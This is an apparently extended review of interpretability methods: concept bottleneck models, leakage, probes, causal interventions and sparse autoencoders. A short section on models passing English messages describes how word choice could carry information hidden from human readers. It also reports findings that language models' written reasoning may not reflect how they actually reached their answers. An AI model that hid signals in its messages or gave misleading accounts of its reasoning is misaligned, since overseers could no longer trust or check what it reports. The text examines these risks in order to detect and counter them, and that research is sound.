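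*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Anita Mahinpei and co-authors demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and only two concepts were active. If these were "is a 3" and "is a 4", and all ten digits were equally common, yes-or-no answers would identify the 3s and 4s but would not help with the other eight digits. Half of those eight are odd, so the best possible accuracy would be 60%. Soft scores allow higher accuracy, because an 8 looks a little like a 3 and a 9 looks a little like a 4. Computing two soft scores amounts to projecting the image onto two directions, which preserves some of its structure for f to use.

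*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage in which a concept's score holds information about other concepts from leakage in which the score holds more information about the answer than the real concept does. It also counts side channels as leakage, since they let information reach f without passing through any named concept.

Since accurate concepts can leak, researchers need a separate test for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes one. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first, and predicts the answer from the first concept, then the first two, and so on. At each step it compares predictions from the model's scores with predictions from the true labels. If a "cloudy sky" score predicts the animal better than actual cloudiness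 does, the extra information must come from somewhere else in the photograph.

Because of leakage, correcting a concept score can make the model's prediction wrong. In the example with dogs and cars, a person might notice that a car has a hooves score of 0.04 and change it to 0, since cars have no hooves. The change would be right about the concept, but it would remove the model's evidence that this was a car, and the model might now classify it as a dog.

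Rounding the scores before f receives them prevents this trick, since 0.02 and 0.04 both become 0. But the model then loses the extra information, and its accuracy falls if the named concepts don't determine the answer. Some designers therefore add a side channel. Colamonaco and colleagues compared several designs on photographs of celebrities, with facial attributes as the concepts. A plain concept bottleneck model scored 81.3% on the concepts and 84.0% on the final task. Two models with side channels scored lower on the concepts (76.8% and 76.3%) but slightly higher on the task (84.8% and 84.7%). We would expect this if their answers depended only partly on the concepts. Such a model fails Barbiero and colleagues' requirement that fixing the concepts should fix the output.

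### When two concepts lead to the same decision

Even a rounded score may stand for the wrong concept. A driving system might have two yes-or-no slots, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a human-written rule that the car must stop if either slot is on. Labelling every concept in every photograph is expensive, so the developers train the system only on whether the car should have stopped. The system could then learn to turn on "pedestrian" for red lights and "red light" for pedestrians. It would still stop and go correctly, so training would not correct the swap. Emanuele Marconato and co-authors, who study systems that combine learned concepts with fixed rules, call this a reasoning shortcut.

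Swapping the slots would start to cause errors when a rule treated the two concepts differently. Suppose a new rule lets a car cross a red light to make way for an ambulance, as long as nobody is in the road. With the slots swapped, a car with an ambulance behind it would wait at a red light even if the road was empty, and it would drive at a pedestrian if the light was green.

We can count how little the stop decision tells the system about its slots. There are four situations: a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. When there is neither, both slots must be off. In each of the other three situations at least one slot must be on, which can happen in three ways. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to fill the slots without ever making a wrong decision, and only one of them is the intended one. Further requirements reduce the number:

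| Requirement, in addition to correct stop decisions | Ways that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Every situation gets a different combination of slots | 6 |
| Correct decisions under the ambulance rule | 4 |
| Each slot responds to only one of the two facts | 2 |
| Correct labels for both concepts in all four situations | 1 |

If the system also had to redraw the scene from its slots, for example, it would need a different combination of slot values for every situation. This would stop it from treating pedestrians and red lights as the same thing, but it wouldn't determine which slot represents which. The ambulance rule fully determines the "pedestrian" slot, but it leaves the "red light" slot undetermined whenever a pedestrian is present, because the car has to stop anyway.

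Requiring each slot to respond to only one fact is a form of modularity, and here it removes 25 of the 27 possibilities. The two that remain are the intended one and the swap, so the system could be perfectly modular and still have both names wrong. One labelled photograph of a pedestrian at a green light would then be enough to decide between them.

Labels help only if the data separate the concepts. If pedestrians in the labelled photographs cross exactly when the light is red, the labels for the two concepts are identical, and a slot that responds only to the traffic light will match the pedestrian labels perfectly. The developers need photographs of people crossing on green and of red lights on empty roads. Further tasks need similarly varied data, since the ambulance rule won't help the system distinguish the two concepts if every ambulance in the training data meets both a pedestrian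 and a red light.

The count also understates the problem in real systems, because it assumes that the slots can depend only on pedestrians and lights. A slot could also respond to other things in a photograph, such as zebra crossings, pushchairs or high-visibility jackets. If f is learned as well, the system has still more options, such as turning "pedestrian" on when the road is clear and learning a negative weight for it.

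### Showing people what each concept looks like

A swap would be easy to notice if people could see what turns each slot on. Colamonaco and colleagues designed their Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for this purpose. A prototype here is a picture of part of an image, such as a single digit, together with a list of the concepts it shows. The model works as follows:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts and masks everything else.
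2. For each part, another network selects the most similar prototype.
3. The part takes on the concepts listed for that prototype, as yes-or-no values.
4. A final function computes the answer from the concepts of all the parts.

Someone can check the complete table of prototypes before using the model. If only two prototypes list the concept "red", the model treats a part as red exactly when it looks like either one. In the driving example, a swap would appear as a row that pairs a picture of a person with the concept "red light", and whoever checks the table could correct or delete that row.

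This only works if the pictures show people everything that the prototypes contain. Inside the network, each prototype is a list of numbers e, which could easily hold information that its picture lacks. The model therefore draws the picture from e, encodes that picture and uses the result, e′ = f_enc(f_image(e)), in place of e. Halfway through training, the procedure also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part, so that people see a realistic picture.

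To test whether people could repair such a model, Colamonaco and colleagues trained it on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels. Some prototypes showed one digit but were labelled as another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on the same labels would have no table of labelled prototypes, so people could not repair it this way.

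Using prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. In identifying bird species, the prototype model reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for a plain concept bottleneck model and 64.5% for an ordinary network. On the celebrity photographs, it scored 83.0%, one point below the plain model, and its concept accuracy was 78.5%, nearly three points below the plain model's. More prototypes make the model more accurate, but people then have more rows to check.

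A table of pictures can also be misunderstood, because a picture doesn't show which of its features matter. A person might approve a row that shows a man in a red coat under "pedestrian", while the network responds mainly to the coat. Using several varied prototypes makes this less likely. The learned prototypes for "brown hair" had different hairstyles, which suggests that the style did not matter. Masking rules out the background. But the network still determines what counts as similar, and the table doesn't show how. The method also suits concepts like "pedestrian" much better than ones like "promise", because people need to be able to recognise the concept in a part of an image.

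### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built named concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The researchers could not find a large enough list of suitable concepts, so they made one. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label the whole training corpus with these concepts, so machines supplied almost all of the supervision that people provide in a classic concept bottleneck model.

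Steerling-8B first turns the text into a list of numbers h, as other language models do. Before it uses h to score possible next tokens, it divides h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for concepts without names, and ε is the residual, or what remains of h. The score for each token is a linear function of h, so it also divides exactly into contributions from k, u and ε. If the model predicts "goal", a user can see how much the concept "football" added to that word's score.

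The sum k + u + ε would equal h even if the concept directions were random, because ε makes up any difference. Madsen and colleagues note that this residual could absorb most of the prediction, which would leave the division correct but useless. To prevent this, they randomly dropped parts of the residual during training and trained u to account for whatever k missed. In the final version, k and u together made up 89% of the total size of the contributions, and the residual made up the rest.

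That figure doesn't measure how much people can understand, because it combines named and unnamed concepts. If the residual contributed 1 unit, the reported share would be 90% whether named concepts contributed 8 units and unnamed ones 1, or the reverse. Steerling-8B has about three unnamed concepts for each named one. The researchers tried removing the residual, which forces everything through k and u, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

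### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs tested the concept names on people. For each concept c, it listed the words w that were unusually common in passages with that label, as measured by P(w | c)/P(w). In the first phase, nine annotators saw these lists for 100 concepts and tried to name each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were incoherent or noisy in 17%, and were borderline in the rest.

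In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other annotators had written averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers had chosen them, so the annotators did not approve every plausible name.

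This is good evidence that many of the names describe recognisable topics, although 34 concepts are only about 0.1% of the library. But the annotators compared the names with words from the corpus, not with the states inside Steerling-8B, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the state called "football" stands for football.

In a separate test of the model itself, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most strongly match the concept's name. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5. It had already reached 3.73 at the end of pretraining, when nothing in the training objective directly rewarded such a match. This is evidence that the names fit, but, as with the expert on patent documents, the "football" direction may reflect only which words tend to appear near "football".

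The training labels also mark whole passages, without specifying which tokens express a concept. The model combines its token scores into a score for the passage, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is the score for the concept at token t. One high token score is enough to bring the passage score close to 1. In a passage about a restaurant in Naples, the model could satisfy the label "Mediterranean cuisine" by turning the concept on at "the". In a later training phase, the researchers used a smaller data set with labels for individual tokens.

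Leakage also remains possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a state called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The state's measured effect on the output would be correct, but its name would describe only part of what it represents. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's own concept scores during pretraining with the labelled ones, which couldn't carry the extra information. They later phased this out because no labels are available when people use the model. That was probably unavoidable, but it left the final stages of training without one of the main safeguards against leakage.

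### Changing concepts in use, and the cost of having them

Interventions provide more direct evidence that the model uses its named concepts. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the hidden states while the model was writing, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2. In tests on 72 concepts after pretraining, the target concept scored 1.07 with the intervention, 0.91 when requested in the prompt, and 0.03 with neither. However, writing quality scored 0.97 with the intervention and 1.59 with the prompt. Roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strong the intervention was, and the researchers associate this problem with less frequent concepts.

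Training the model specifically to respond to such interventions then raised the concept score to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. The improvement is useful for controlling the model, but it is weaker evidence about meaning, because part of this training rewarded the model for producing words typical of the concept.

The loss in performance from building in concepts is hard to isolate. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so some of the gap is not due to the concepts. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for LLaMA 3 8B.

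The researchers made a fairer comparison by training small models with and without the concept parts. They report that these parts changed the relationship between computing power and performance by a small, fixed amount, not by a penalty that grew with model size. The concept parts made up about 89% of a ten-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so the smallest models are a poor guide to how the parts affect large ones.

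Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models. They report that language models built according to their theory match equivalent opaque ones. That may be right, but how much accuracy a model loses will depend on what its designers require. They can add named concepts beside an unrestricted channel with little loss. It is much harder to make a general language model represent everything it has learned using concepts that people have already named, and Steerling-8B doesn't attempt this.

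### When the parts exchange English

Designers could avoid special concept slots by having the parts of a system pass messages in English. One model might describe the road, and a second might use the description to decide whether to stop. Anyone could read the messages, and the second model would depend on them if it had no other information about the road.

If both models were trained on human writing, their words will probably start out with roughly the usual meanings. But further training on the stop decision alone does nothing to preserve those meanings. "Red light" and "pedestrian" could swap meanings, just as the slots could, and the messages would still be fluent English. The car would also drive correctly until it had to treat the two differently, such as when an ambulance arrives.

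Word choice can also leak information. If a message has 20 places where either of two expressions would do, such as "car" or "vehicle", the first model could choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, messages that a person would take to mean the same thing. The second model could learn to respond to those choices. Rewording each message before delivery would remove much of this information, as rounding does for soft scores. If the decision changed after a faithful rewording, that would suggest that something other than the ordinary meaning had mattered.

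The messages may also omit what drove the result. Madsen and colleagues draw on several studies, up to 2025, of the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. They conclude that a model can write a plausible argument but reach its answer for entirely different internal reasons, because ordinary training doesn't tie the text to the hidden computation. When two separate models communicate only in text, the second at least has to rely on what it receives. But the first model's reasons for writing "the road is clear" can still be hidden, and if the second model also has a camera, it may hardly use the message.

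A developer could give the messages to a person who had no part in the training and ask what the car should do. If the person and the second model disagreed, the words would not have their usual meaning. But if the test included only ordinary traffic, they would agree even if "red light" and "pedestrian" were swapped, since the person would stop for either.

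## How can one test whether a part of a system represents a human concept?

A part's label, such as "dog" or "red light", needs testing whether designers chose it in advance or researchers added it later. The weakest tests show only that the part contains information about the concept, and the strongest show that the system uses that information as people do. A part that passes the weak tests can easily fail the strong ones.

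### Labelling a feature from examples

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of such descriptions. Like the labels for experts, these descriptions may not fit passages that activate the feature more weakly, so researchers need to test them on new text.

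Suppose a feature has the label "dog". In a test text of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 refer to dogs. The feature is active on 2,000 tokens, and 800 of those refer to dogs. Two numbers describe the match:

- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the feature: 800/1,000 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of the feature's activations where the concept is present: 800/2,000 = 40%.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the feature is correct on 98.6% of the tokens, while a feature that was never active would be correct on 99%.

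The errors can suggest a better label. If most of the 1,200 false alarms are cats and horses, the feature may stand for "animal". A feature with high precision and low recall may stand for something narrower, such as "puppy". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore use F1 in *Steering LLMs?* to look for features with both high precision and high recall. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.53 in the example.

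Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If half of the test tokens referred to dogs, the same feature would have a precision of 98.5% and an F1 of 0.88. Jørgensen and Hansen recalculate F1 as if every concept were equally common, which makes scores for different concepts comparable. But estimating how often the label will be wrong in ordinary text requires the concept's actual frequency in that text.

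In another approach, called simulation, a second language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In 2023, Steven Bills and co-authors used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so this result is weaker evidence about features from sparse autoencoders. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may partly reflect the second model's skill at matching patterns.

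Researchers seldom ask people to judge the descriptions. Of the 19 studies Feldhus and Kopf list, eleven evaluated their descriptions with some form of simulation, seven used human judges, and only three tested whether the description correctly predicted the feature's effect on the output. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that human evaluation is rare because it is costly, because it is difficult to say what a component with several meanings does, and because researchers have mostly written explanations for other experts. This is a serious gap for claims about *human* concepts, because the label has to match people's usage.

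### Probes and control tasks

A concept may be present in a network's activations even if no single feature matches it. A probe can be used to test a whole layer for the concept, but a flexible probe may itself learn to recognise the concept from whatever information about the input the activations contain.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to test whether a probe could have memorised its labels. Suppose a probe that identifies nouns is right 95% of the time. The researcher then gives every word a random label, so that "river" might always count as a noun and "table" never, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. If the second probe is right 90% of the time, the first probe's selectivity is 95 − 90 = 5 percentage points. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the second probe must have memorised them word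 by word. The first probe could have learned most of the real labels in the same way.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of neurons reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more complex probe was slightly more accurate, but its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy.

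Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word may simply be easier to identify from the first layer.

Low selectivity makes a probe's accuracy poor evidence for the concept, but doesn't show that the concept is missing. Researchers also dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, where the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had found to be the most selective still scored 74.48% on random labels. The paper questions whether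 such a score must be due to the probe alone. This seems fair, because activations usually identify the word, which is enough to look up its random label.

One alternative is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes this measure, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and its complexity. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes many bits to describe, so it scores worse than a simple probe with the same accuracy.

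Researchers can also design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. For a "dog" probe that might rely on leads, researchers could similarly shuffle the labels among photographs with a lead and, separately, among those without one. A probe that only detected leads would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

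### Removing and adding a representation

To find out whether the system uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations.

Barez and colleagues describe a method called amnesic probing, which removes whatever a linear probe reads. If w is the probe's direction and h is the list of activations, the method replaces h with

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w.

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), then hᵀw = 3 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h̃ = (0.5, −0.5). The product h̃ᵀw is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. Researchers often repeat the procedure, because a new probe may find the same information in another direction.

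The effect on the system has to be large and specific. Suppose a driving system responds correctly to 90% of pedestrians before the removal and 45% after it. Barez and colleagues' necessity score is the share of performance lost, here 1 − 45/90 = 0.5. If performance also falls by 5 percentage points on cyclists and 10 on traffic lights, specificity is the pedestrian share of the total drop, 45/(45 + 5 + 10) = 0.75. Removing the same number of random directions provides a baseline, since almost any damage may make a system worse. If removal has no effect, the system may still use a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

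A researcher can also run the opposite test, adding a multiple of w to the activations and checking whether the output changes in the way the concept's name suggests. If this makes a language model write about dogs, the direction can cause such output. The test doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction for that purpose, especially if the change is much larger than any that occurs naturally.

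### Swapping a representation between two inputs

A more precise test uses values that the system produces itself. Atticus Geiger and co-authors developed it as part of their theory of causal abstraction, which makes precise what it means for a simple causal model to describe a complicated system. The test is called an interchange intervention:

1. The researcher writes down the simple model, with a variable for the concept, and specifies which internal state corresponds to that variable.
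2. She runs the system on a base input and a source input.
3. She runs the base input again, but replaces the state with its value from the source.
4. She makes the same replacement in the simple model and checks whether the two outputs match.

The score is the share of input pairs for which they match. If they match for every pair and every variable, the simple model is an abstraction of the system.

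For example, in the simple model of the driving system with the ambulance rule, the car stops if there is a pedestrian, or if the light is red and there is no ambulance behind. The researcher thinks a certain state stands for "pedestrian". Her base input has a red light, no pedestrian and an ambulance behind, so the car drives on. She then copies in the state from a scene with a pedestrian, a green light and no ambulance. If the state stands for "pedestrian", the simple model now has a pedestrian, a red light and an ambulance behind, so the car should stop.

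The car would also stop if the state stood for the final decision to stop, since the source scene led to that decision. A second source input, with a red light, an empty road and no ambulance, separates these possibilities:

| What the state stands for | Copied from a pedestrian at a green light | Copied from a red light and an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | Stops | Drives on |
| "Red light" | Drives on | Drives on |
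| The decision to stop | Stops | Stops |

Each row lists a different pair of predicted results, so two swaps are enough to choose between these three descriptions. The swaps could not rule out "person in a bright coat" unless some of the pedestrians were dressed differently.

Many systems output probabilities, so a swap may succeed only partly. If the probability of stopping is 0.1 for the base input, 0.9 for the source and 0.7 after the swap, the swap has recovered (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 75% of the difference. Barez and colleagues note that this measure becomes unreliable when the base and source outputs are nearly the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

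Swaps can also test a direction found by a probe. The researcher copies only the component of the activations along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. This tests whether the system uses the information that the probe detects.

### Does the system use the concept as people do?

A state could pass all these tests and still stand for "furry animal on a lead". The tests can support the strongest claim only if they include cases where the human concept applies but a rival concept doesn't, or the reverse.

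Testing a system on boundary cases requires first finding out how people judge them. If 95 out of 100 people call a shaved dog a dog, a system that classifies it otherwise probably has a different concept. If people split evenly over a wolf hybrid, either answer is compatible with the human concept, though ideally the system should also be less certain about such cases.

Some existing benchmarks include a limited version of this test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find words that are related to a concept but also have an unrelated sense, and to write passages using the unrelated sense. For "dog", such a passage could be about hot dogs. These passages help test whether a part of a system represents the concept or only the words associated with it, but they don't test whether it distinguishes dogs from wolves.

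Another useful test is to try a probe on data unlike its training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary data and then tested them on eight altered data sets. The changes included a different language, misspelt names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes built from sparse autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary linear probes. One task was to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The autoencoder probe used eight features, including one described as "mentions of living rooms" and another as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". It did better on the altered text when it used only the feature that another language model had ranked as most relevant, which suggests that some of the others reflected accidents of the training data.

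Tests of inference check what a system concludes from a concept, as well as whether it decides that the concept applies. Suppose a language model has read a story about a dog, and a researcher swaps its "dog" state for the "cat" state from another story. If the state plays the role of the human concept, the model should say that the animal was once a kitten and is likely to purr, but its answer about the colour of the animal's collar should not change. The edits that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome were a similar test, with mixed results.

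People can also test the label directly. Barez and colleagues propose asking them to predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. If people who know a state's name correctly predict the effect of changing that state in 70% of cases, and people who don't know the name do so in 55%, the name improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe a more demanding standard, under which users should be able to predict which concepts an input will activate, and then predict the output from those concepts. A name that merely sounds right for the strongest examples is unlikely to help with both predictions.

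### How well do current methods score?

Wu and colleagues compared several methods on 500 concepts in two language models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. To test steering, they changed the model's activations to bring a concept into its answers. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was zero if any rating was zero.

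| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

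Difference in means is about the simplest method. It takes the average activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

Counting words detects the concepts almost as well as the probe does, without using the model's activations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical quirks in the passages, which a language model wrote. The probe's score of 0.940 is therefore weak evidence that the model's activations are organised around these concepts.

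The linear probe was near the top for detection but at the bottom for steering, which also shows that reading a concept can differ greatly from using it. A direction can separate two groups of passages well without the model's later layers responding to it in the same way. Prompting scored far higher than any other method at steering, but this is partly because developers train models to follow instructions.

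The low detection score for sparse autoencoders seems to be largely a problem with labels. Using labelled examples to choose the features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which means that many of the autoencoders contained a suitable feature under another name. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labelling tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the better-matched features were no better for steering.

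Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the steering result. They matched features in the larger of the two models to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. With these labels, features from several forums steered the model about as well as LoRA, a retraining method that scored 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' comparison, though prompting still worked better. The matching relied mostly on when a feature was active, and leaving out the one step that used its effect on the output made little difference. This suggests that a carefully matched label often predicts what a feature causes. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, at most 50 per forum, so their results are better evidence about good features than about typical ones.

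They also found that the language model rating the answers sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that was plainly about the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the language model on some scores. The trial was too small to settle whether the automatic ratings favour particular methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to other methods of building probes improves performance. They used 113 data sets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the best method on one set of examples and measured its performance on another. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also did not meaningfully improve performance when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common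 than the other or when some labels were wrong.

Results for images seem similar. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that autoencoder features should in theory give cleaner concept directions than linear probes, but that the evidence suggests they often do not. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that simple methods are better at finding concepts researchers have already chosen, and recommends autoencoders for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but researchers would still have to test each discovery in other ways.

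### A combined protocol

Suppose a developer claims that a state in a driving system represents "pedestrian". Steps 2 and 3 below test whether the state carries information about pedestrians, step 4 tests whether the system uses that information, and steps 5 and 6 test whether it uses it as people would. Barez and colleagues point out that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary, so the developer should set the thresholds before seeing the results.

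1. Ask people which cases count as pedestrians, which are unclear and what follows from there being one. List rival descriptions, such as "person in a bright coat", "zebra crossing" and "reason to stop".
2. Measure precision and recall on new scenes, with pedestrians as common as in real traffic. It counts against the claim if one of the rival descriptions fits the activations better.
3. Train a simple probe, and compare it with probes trained on shuffled labels and with a detector that sees only the background. If the probe does no better than these, its accuracy gives no support to the claim.
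4. Remove the state, swap it between scenes that separate the rivals, and make random changes of the same size. Repeat this with different random seeds. It counts against the claim if the car's decisions don't follow the simple model, or if random changes have similar effects. If only the removal has no effect, the developer should look for a second copy.
5. Repeat the swaps with boundary cases, in unfamiliar places and with questions about what the pedestrian might do next, if the system can answer them. It counts against the claim if the system differs from people where people agree with each other.
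6. Give the name to people who had no part in the work, and ask them to predict which new scenes will activate the state and what changing it will do. It counts against the name if they predict no better than people who haven't seen it.

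## Why can these tests give the wrong answer?

A developer could carry out all six steps and still be wrong about the "pedestrian" state. Two different accounts of a network can pass the same tests, and some methods find concepts even in networks that have learned nothing. People are also too quick to name patterns, and they don't always agree on what a concept covers.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

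Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. Only the first method has a step for "both are true", so we need to know which method a network uses to know whether it has that concept.

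The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. In one with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers tried two approaches:

- They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that always matched the neuron's activations. There were about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
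- They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. To count as a match, swapping activations between inputs had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted, every time. They found 159 matches, and both algorithms had some.

The first count excludes trivial variants, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. Many of the remaining explanations probably differ only in which neurons they involve, and that difference matters little for a claim about concepts. But since both algorithms matched perfectly, the tests also did not show which steps the network performs.

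Two yes-or-no inputs allow only four combinations, so we would expect many explanations to fit. But when Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though there was no clear further reduction beyond four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Large language models may not have this problem, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone would have to show why.

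They also ask whether we need a unique explanation at all. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets a developer predict and control a system, it may not matter that another explanation would too. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't support the claim that a system has a particular concept if an equally good explanation leaves that concept out. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in these experiments.

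### A flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

Researchers often apply an invertible map φ to a layer's activations h to get new variables z = φ(h). They replace some of these variables with values from another input, then use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. If φ is linear, this is a change of basis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

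- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

These assumptions are fairly mild. To understand the result, we can think of φ as a lookup table. If every road scene produces its own activations, a complicated enough φ can identify the scene, look up whether it contains a pedestrian and put the answer in a separate variable. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can look up activations that make the car do whatever the algorithm requires. The network might have no state for "pedestrian", because φ can supply the answer itself.

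Sutter and colleagues showed that a map like this can be learned in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times. With a flexible map, the swaps matched this algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which could not do the task and so are not covered by the theorem.

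In a different task, a small network had to compare two pairs of inputs, and a flexible map failed to match the network to one of the three algorithms that the researchers tried. They think the map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

One useful way to restrict the map is to require it to be linear. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Another is to test the map on unfamiliar material. A flexible map did badly on sentences with names that were not in its training data. In the driving example, a developer could train the map in one city and test it in another, and could also try it on an untrained copy of the system. If "pedestrian" fits the untrained copy equally well, the match is not evidence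 of anything the system has learned.

However, the linear restriction assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, which may be wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which networks seem to encode some concepts non-linearly. A linear map would miss these concepts, while a more flexible one might find concepts that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks, and note that the older debate about how complex a probe should be didn't produce one either.

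### Features without learning

Sparse autoencoders are also much less selective than their results suggest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models, on copies with random weights, and on a control version in which each word got a new random code each time it appeared. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones.

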